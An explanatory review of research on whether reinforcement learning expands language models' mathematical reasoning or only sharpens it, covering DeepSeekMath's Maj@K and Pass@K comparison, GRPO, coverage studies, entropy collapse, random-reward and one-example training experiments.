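# Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or sharpen what a language model already has? DeepSeekMath's Maj@K and Pass@K finding

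## What DeepSeekMath measured and why its authors inferred sharpening

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2024 about whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time, which is called sharpening.

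*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provided early and much-cited evidence by comparing a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters before and after RL. After RL, the model's most common answer was right on more problems, but the share of problems it solved at least once in K attempts did not go up. The researchers concluded, with some hedging, that RL had made the model's output steadier without adding fundamental ability.

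### From base model to RL

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In pretraining, it learns that distribution by predicting the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Shao and colleagues started from a programming model and pretrained it on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They then instruction-tuned it, training it to imitate worked solutions to 776,000 problems in English and Chinese. Reinforcement learning started from that instruction-tuned model, not from the base model.

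For the RL stage Shao and colleagues introduced an algorithm of their own, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an answer should be expected to score. GRPO drops that network and compares answers with each other. For each question the model samples a group of answers, 64 in DeepSeekMath. If answer i earns reward r_i, its "advantage" is

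A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative advantage. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If half the answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one answer in 64 is correct, it has an advantage of about +7.9 and each wrong one about −0.13. If all 64 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) points out. GRPO also limits the size of each update and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability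 distribution differs from another.

### Two ways of scoring many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

Pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

for that problem, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy.

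Maj@k is the share of problems for which the most common final answer among k samples is correct. It depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on p, the probability that a single sample is correct. With enough samples, the most common answer will be the one the model is most likely to produce. A correct answer with probability 0.20 therefore wins if every wrong answer is less likely than that, while a correct answer with probability 0.45 loses if a wrong answer has probability 0.50.

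Maj@k therefore rises when the correct answer becomes more common than the most common wrong answer. This hardly changes Pass@k at large k, because the model already produced the correct answer often enough for the problem to count as solved. Pass@k changes when a correct answer with a probability near 1/k becomes more or less likely.

### The experiment

Shao and colleagues ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions from the instruction-tuning data, all related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They scored solutions with a reward model, a separate network trained on judgments of whether answers were correct. Single-answer accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose on Chinese benchmarks that the RL questions did not cover, for instance from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems.

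To find out why RL had worked, DeepSeekMath compares repeated samples from the model before and after RL, plotting Maj@K and Pass@K for both benchmarks. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. RL raised Maj@K but not Pass@K. The results appear only as curves, but for a sense of scale, the paper reports elsewhere that a majority vote over 64 samples brings the RL model to 60.9% on MATH, about nine points above its single-answer score.

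DeepSeekMath suggests that the gain came from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". On this reading, the correct answer was already among the few that the model tended to produce, and RL made the model give it more often.

In its discussion of future work, DeepSeekMath suggests that its own training recipe may have caused this result, and it does not claim that the result holds for RL in general. The recipe reused questions from the instruction-tuning stage and sampled answers with what the paper calls naive nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set threshold. A model trained this way gets few unusual solutions to learn from, all for questions whose solutions were already in its instruction-tuning data. The paper proposes trying unfamiliar questions and search-based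 sampling. It also warns that RL may merely stabilize the language model's output distribution unless the reward model generalizes to unfamiliar questions.

The evidence is also narrow, covering one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model's instruction tuning had already included GSM8K and MATH problems, so it may have gained whatever new ability those problems could provide before RL began. The experiment also used a learned reward model, whereas most later work uses RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. A learned reward model can be wrong, and RL will then reinforce its errors.

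The benchmarks also left limited room for Pass@K to rise. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, sampled from the same RL model on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. It reached a Pass@k of 90% with over 100 answers per problem, and DeepSeekMath models solved more than 99% of the problems with enough attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, raise the same problem for base models, which solve nearly all of MATH-500 within 1,024 attempts. This limited room weakens the DeepSeekMath result but doesn't fully account for it. A tenth of the problems were still unsolved at around 100 attempts, so a large increase in the range of problems the model could solve could have shown up on MATH. GSM8K left much less room for improvement, because the starting model was already right 83% of the time on the first try.

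### What ideal RL would do to the two measures

Theory gives a baseline for judging the flat Pass@K curve. RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where π0 is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible π has a closed form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive:

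π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r/β).

Here x is the problem, y an answer and r its reward. At its optimum, training reweights the old distribution, much as a statistician updates a prior on new evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that this optimum is unique.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The odds of being correct, p/(1−p), therefore grow by the same factor, exp(1/β), on every problem.

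Suppose the weight of the correct answer is tripled on each of two problems. On problem A, the correct answer starts with probability 0.40, one wrong answer has 0.45, and other wrong answers share the remaining 0.15. Tripling the first gives weights of 1.20, 0.45 and 0.15, which sum to 1.80, so the correct answer now has probability 0.67 and the leading wrong answer has 0.25. A majority vote over 64 samples was right about one time in three before the change and is almost always right after it, while Pass@64 is practically 1 in both cases.

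On problem B, the correct answer has probability 0.01, and a wrong answer is far more common. The reweighting raises the correct answer's probability to 0.029. The majority vote is still wrong, but Pass@64 rises from 0.47 to 0.85.

| | Probability of a correct answer | Likeliest answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A, before | 0.40 | wrong | about 1 |
| Problem A, odds tripled | 0.67 | correct | about 1 |
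| Problem B, before | 0.01 | wrong | 0.47 |
| Problem B, odds tripled | 0.029 | wrong | 0.85 |
| Problem B, if training cut it instead | 0.002 | wrong | 0.12 |

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that, in general, expected Pass@k cannot fall for any k under this reweighting, because the chance of a correct answer never goes down and 1 − (1−p)^k rises with p. They also show that reweighting need not make a model's answers more alike. For example, if the correct answer starts with probability 0.1 and its odds grow ninefold, correct and incorrect outcomes become equally likely, so the distribution is more spread out than before.

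The flat Pass@K curve in DeepSeekMath falls short of what ideal reweighting would produce. If RL had multiplied the odds of a correct answer equally on every problem, problems like B would have raised both Pass@K and Maj@K, at least on benchmarks with many such problems. Shao and colleagues' results are more consistent with RL improving problems like A and leaving problems like B unchanged on average. That average could also stay flat if some problems became easier and others harder. Yue and colleagues later reported that Pass@k at large k fell below the starting model's, as in the table's last row, which ideal reweighting cannot explain.

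One of several possible explanations is that the theorem treats each problem as if training could optimize it separately and completely. Real training uses a finite set of questions and updates parameters shared by all problems, so the model's answers to test problems change only as a side effect. The trained model can be very far from the optimum. DeepSeekMath used a KL coefficient of 0.04. With a 0/1 reward, the optimum for that coefficient would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(25), about 70 billion, and make a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain. Accuracy on MATH rose by five percentage points. The comparison is loose because DeepSeekMath used a learned reward score and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but no rescaling of that kind makes the optimum a good description of the trained model.

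*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO itself and also predicts improvement. It considers an idealized version over repeated rounds with 0/1 rewards and finds that, under mild assumptions, the success rate converges to a value above the reference model's. In practice, the success rate stays near that value only if approximation, sampling and optimization errors are small.

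Sampling error affects rare answers most. RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one during training, and the chance that a group of 64 samples contains one is Pass@64. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, more than half of all groups contain no correct answer. At 0.2%, 88% of groups contain none, so the model has few chances to improve on a problem once its success rate has fallen that low. The optimizer may add another bias. He et al. trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO and found that training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely but hardly ever that of the rarest ones, although nothing in the GRPO objective requires this.

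Researchers knew before DeepSeekMath that RL can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. Korbak and colleagues showed in 2022 that without a KL penalty, if one output scores highest, the optimal policy is to produce that output every time. They listed cases of falling diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. This collapse doesn't hurt Pass@k as long as the remaining output is correct. Pass@k falls when training concentrates the model on a wrong answer, or leads it to apply a habit that works on some problems to others where it fails.

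### Ability relative to a number of attempts

Shao and colleagues wrote of "fundamental capabilities", and the phrase is hard to make exact. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, which never outputs exactly zero. Wu and colleagues draw the consequence that every finite answer the generation rules permit has some positive probability, including every correct proof of every theorem short enough to write down. In that sense RL can never make a possible answer out of an impossible one. (Nucleus sampling does set the tail to zero, so the statement holds for the model and not for every way of sampling from it.)

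The sense is useless in practice. Yue and colleagues remark that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large. The chance of producing one particular 500-token solution from a vocabulary of 100,000 is 1 in 10^2500 per attempt.

Experiments measure whether a model solves a problem within a set number of attempts, and that number may determine whether RL appears to add ability or sharpen it. RL triples the model's odds of solving problem B. Before RL, the model fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, while after RL it usually succeeds at least once. Someone who stops at 64 attempts could well conclude that RL expanded the model's ability. With 1,000 attempts, the earlier model is also almost certain to succeed, so the same change in probability counts as sharpening.

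Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Sixty-four failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures lower that limit to about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 attempts. But in mathematics, checkers normally test only the final answer, so a larger k also gives a model more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning or luck, which Pass@k counts as a solution.

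## Comparing models before and after RL over many attempts

Yue and colleagues repeated DeepSeekMath's comparison on a much wider range of models and tasks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They measured each model's coverage, the set of problems it solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts. In their main comparisons, coverage shrank after RL, whereas it should stay about the same if RL only sharpens a model and grow if RL makes new problems solvable (expansion).

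### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. They compared each with a public version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding correct final answers. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, because they often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without examples.

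With one attempt, the RL models were ahead of their base models. Two further RL models, known for strong results on AIME (a US competition with 30 problems a year), led by up to almost 30 points. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook the RL models after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook their RL versions in programming and visual mathematics, where they had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation (training on solutions written by a stronger model).

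On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the RL model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B base model themselves, on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH, and tested it at several points:

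| GRPO steps | Training problems, Pass@1 | Training problems, Pass@256 | Test problems, Pass@1 | Test problems, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

From step 150 to step 450, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while Pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. Most of the drop in test coverage therefore came late, when the model was improving mainly on the training problems.

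Six RL algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results. On the test problems, Pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, and Pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. So coverage doesn't always fall, even in this paper, and the change can be very small. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), applying standard RLVR to five starting models lowered mean Pass@256 by only 0.5 points.

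Yue and colleagues tested a 7B model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's solutions, and it clearly beat its base model at every k. This shows that Pass@k can detect expansion. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same 7B base model on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, raised Pass@256 on Minerva from 63% to 67%, while RL lowered it to 55%, although the RL model did better than the fine-tuned one on a single attempt. Cai and colleagues combined RL with a few teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of the model's ability, and raised mean Pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models.

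Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the RL model's solutions were already among those the base model would produce. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, on average per token. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's answers was low, about the same as on its own more likely answers. This test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it makes the claim plausible for those problems but can't establish it in general.

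### Longer training and weaker starting points

The main counterclaim comes from work on ProRL (prolonged RL), a 2025 training recipe. Wu and colleagues summarize the position as follows: coverage fails to grow only in specialized domains where the starting model was already well trained, and RL can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. ProRL uses a KL penalty and other changes to GRPO to keep a long training run from collapsing, and it periodically replaces the reference model with the current one.

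Under the ideal reweighting described earlier, each reset of the reference model would let training multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) again, so m stages would multiply them by exp(m/β). In principle, this could make a very rare solution common, provided the model samples it often enough to learn from it. There is also much more room for improvement on types of puzzle that the starting model handles badly than on familiar mathematics.

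Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's checkpoints against the starting model, which was a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters rather than a base model. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On dice puzzles, ProRL solved everything within 32 attempts. The starting model had solved only 36% after 256 attempts, so a test that ended there would have suggested that RL had expanded the set of puzzles the model could solve, but with 8,192 attempts the starting model solved them all too.

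On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring graphs with 20 vertices | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet (answers in a structured list) | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |

On the graph puzzles, the starting model was catching up quickly from 41% at 1,024 attempts, so more attempts might have closed the gap. On boxnet, the gap was wider at 16,384 attempts than at 1,024, making this the study's strongest case for expansion. Some of ProRL's advantage may come from formatting. It had trained on puzzles from the same collection, Reasoning Gym, while the starting model often gave answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues corrected for many such errors, but they still list more reliable formatting as a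 possible cause, along with a better ability to combine partial skills.

Across the other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, language and factual questions, ProRL's second version gained 48 questions and lost 175. Only 9 of the gains were in mathematics. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Some of the loss concerns memory more than reasoning, since the first version lost 26 questions and gained 3 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The totals exclude Reasoning Gym, where ProRL had its clearest gains but also some losses. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, for instance, the first version scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024.

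Coverage rose in at least one small study. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K over the course of RL. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and Pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The Pass@256 gain amounts to three of 128 problems, and the first checkpoint had already gone through 200 steps of RL. Bangera and Gupta still interpret the result as sharpening, partly because simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations detected planted arithmetic errors equally well throughout training. That test covers one kind of internal representation and provides little evidence about whether the model can solve new problems.

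### Lucky guesses

If the starting model's answers are more varied, it has more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so its lead at large k may be partly spurious. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the final answer are correct. They argue that RLVR implicitly promotes correct reasoning and that ordinary Pass@k hides this.

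Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses. They read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses should matter most. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. Before the AIME check, they had removed 12 of the 30 problems as easy to guess, and the two models' curves still crossed on the other 18.

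The programming results are also hard to attribute to guessing, because a wrong program rarely passes every test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. It could still affect individual comparisons in mathematics, since the two 7B models differed by only four problems on AIME 2024 and the hand check covered only a few problems. These checks address whether sound reasoning ever occurs, but they leave open whether RL makes it more frequent.

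### Gains hidden by larger losses

After RL, a model may solve some new problems but lose the ability to solve a larger number of others, so a falling average doesn't prove that RL added nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training makes this outcome likely. RLVR often samples eight rollouts (complete answers) per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, about 1.4 × 10^−15. Pass@256 for that problem is already practically 1, so further training on it can make the model more reliable but can't raise its coverage.

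Such training still changes the model and tends to concentrate probability on the solutions it already favors, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate, but the argument doesn't require a precise one. After allowing for the uncertainty, they calculate that a small improvement on a problem with no observed success adds about 32 times as much to expected Pass@256 as the same improvement on a problem with one success.

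Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, was trained on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The share of problems on which at least seven of eight rollouts were correct grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the training went to problems the model already solved almost every time. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The drop in Pass@256 resembles the late losses in Yue and colleagues' own training run.

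Chen and colleagues then tracked 976 test problems individually. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two epochs, the RL model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

| RL model | Attempts | Problems gained | Problems lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 2 (1.5B) | up to 8,192 | 48 | 175 | Wu and colleagues |
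| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | up to 4,096 | 8 | 23 | Wu and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-1B | 256 | 83 | 104 | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 20 epochs | 256 | 38 | 152 | Chen and colleagues |

Many of the 38 gains may be noise. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two tests together produce one success, that success is equally likely to fall in either test. Chen and colleagues calculate that it takes five successes, all after training, to bring the chance of such a one-sided result down to about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet this standard, while 32 of the 152 losses meet its reverse, with all the successes before training. Among hundreds of problems, a few will meet the standard by luck, so the evidence for lasting gains is weak and much less certain than the evidence for losses.

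A second experiment trained only on problems where all eight current rollouts had failed. This raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Standard GRPO provides no training signal when all rewards in a group are equal, so Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it to the rest of its group. Training therefore made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for alternatives.

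The restricted training may have mostly strengthened solutions the model could already produce. Eight failed rollouts are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight rollouts 87% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that RL taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

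Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that gives most weight to problems with few successes. The trained model's Pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more of the 30 problems. These experiments show more clearly how to avoid losing coverage than how to expand it. All of them used one 7B model and one training set, with a single run per method.

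### Entropy collapse and lost diversity

Many researchers attribute the loss of coverage to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are, and when it is low, repeated attempts are nearly alike. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Cui and colleagues that entropy falls sharply early in RLVR. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO. Average entropy per token started at about 0.25 and dropped to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps.

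Reinforcing an already likely token concentrates the model's distribution and lowers its entropy, while reinforcing a rare one does the opposite. A model mostly samples likely tokens, so rewards usually reinforce those, and Xu and colleagues found that the updates lowering entropy consistently outweighed those raising it. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) likewise identify tokens with positive advantages as the main drivers of entropy collapse. They found that the speed of the collapse depends on the diversity of the training data, the limit on the size of each update, and the reuse of rollouts from earlier versions of the model.

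To test whether low entropy explains the lost coverage, Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, another competition benchmark, this meant raising it from 0.6 to 0.9. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss. If training has cut a solution's probability to almost zero, a higher temperature can't readily restore it.

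Entropy per token can even rise while answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from ProRL and its starting model. After RL, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Lower answer entropy reduces coverage when the model stops producing the correct answer, but it can also be harmless, since a model that is right more often will give the same answer more often.

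Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that this happens mainly on problems the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts. GRPO seldom samples these rare solutions and so does little to preserve them, while training on easier problems keeps changing the model. Zhou applies a KL penalty only to problems the base model failed in all eight trial attempts, and trains normally on the rest. Over three training runs, this gave better Pass@1 and coverage than standard GRPO. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a weak KL penalty on every problem left Pass@1 about the same but considerably lowered coverage, measured by Pass@128.

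Zhou shields problems without an observed success from ordinary training, while Chen and colleagues concentrate training on them. Both approaches preserved more coverage than standard training. This makes sense if much of the damage to rarely solved problems is a side effect of training on easier ones. Chen and colleagues reduce that side effect, and Zhou counteracts it.

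## Changing the reward, the training data or the decoding

Before-and-after comparisons show how much RL changes a model's results, but not which part of the training causes the change. Other experiments remove one part at a time: the correct rewards, the variety of training problems, or the training itself. Any gain that remains can't depend on the part that was removed.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues, who are not the DeepSeekMath team, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in RLVR rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or nothing.

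Random rewards differ from noisy ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Most of the rewards were still right, so training favored correct answers overall. With coin-flip rewards, training is as likely to penalize a correct answer as a wrong one, and over many flips GRPO's updates for any given answer average out to zero.

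Rulin Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update. With the usual limit of 20%, training can raise a token's probability from 0.02 to only about 0.024 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.85 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.02, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens than for common ones, so training on random rewards could gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This would help a model that already tends to reason in ways that lead to the right answer.

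*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved under random rewards, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in this model's training. It reduced entropy, which rose when clipping was off, but accuracy could improve either way, so the gain doesn't depend on clipping.

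### Memorized problems and model strength

A simpler explanation is contamination: the test problems were already in the pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

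Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The team also found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, sharply lowers the Qwen base models' accuracy. Much of the apparent RL gain on MATH-500 only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it gets without the template.

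In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the trained model. They examined questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterward. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on these MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. In a more selective test, they weakened certain neurons only when a detector flagged a question as memorized. This removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench.

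These results make it likely that memorization contributed to the gain, but 109 of the 128 answers survived the selective test. Yan and colleagues also treat every question that turned from wrong to right on a contaminated benchmark as leaked, which assumes part of what they want to show. They class Minerva as contaminated, for instance, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of its problems. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model did no better on Minerva, so memorization probably did not cause the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found there.

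Chen, Li and colleagues argue that gains from random rewards depend more on model strength than on contamination. If 14 of 16 sampled answers are correct, random rewards can reinforce at most two wrong ones. They report that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved under random rewards as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no similar gain, even though it may also have memorized test problems.

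This argument explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but it explains less well why they help. In the paper's formulas, random rewards destroy, on average, exactly as much useful signal as correct rewards would have provided, so no signal is left to favor correct answers. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorization, because the paper reports that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

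Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the contamination problem by using newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems. They also trained OLMo-2-7B from checkpoints saved at different points in its development:

| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Accuracy before RL | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
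| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | large | 26.8 points |

Mid-training is a later stage that uses a smaller, curated mixture of text with more task-related material. At the start of this stage, random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points, which came from four of eight runs that reached 59% to 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This instability may help explain why earlier work found little effect in OLMo2.

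Mao and colleagues also trained the two later checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both learned from the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference. In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. A model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. Training on random rewards can apparently strengthen a general way of responding to math questions, even if the training prompts contain no question.

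No single explanation covers all of these findings. They show that accuracy can rise a lot, especially for Qwen on MATH-500, without the model learning which answers are correct. Correct rewards can still help, though. At the end of pretraining, they raised OLMo-2's accuracy by about 75 points more than random rewards did.

### Training on one problem

Another way to limit what a model can learn is to keep the reward correct but train on only one problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). They filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy.

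| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Most of the other problems tested also raised the MATH500 score by around 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward. Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains in other models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

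One of the successful problems asks for the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The base model had trouble only with the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The answer key is slightly wrong: it says 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7. The base model gave 12.7 in 58% of its samples and 12.8 in 6%, so the reward trained it to give the less accurate answer.

Within 100 steps, the model earned the reward on this problem almost every time, but its average score on the six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Late in training, its reasoning on the practice problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

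Wang and colleagues also removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model only to make its output more varied. This raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the one-problem experiment. They attribute much of the improvement from training on the full dataset, and on some single problems, to correcting the format of the answers. They found that training on the sail problem also brought gains beyond formatting.

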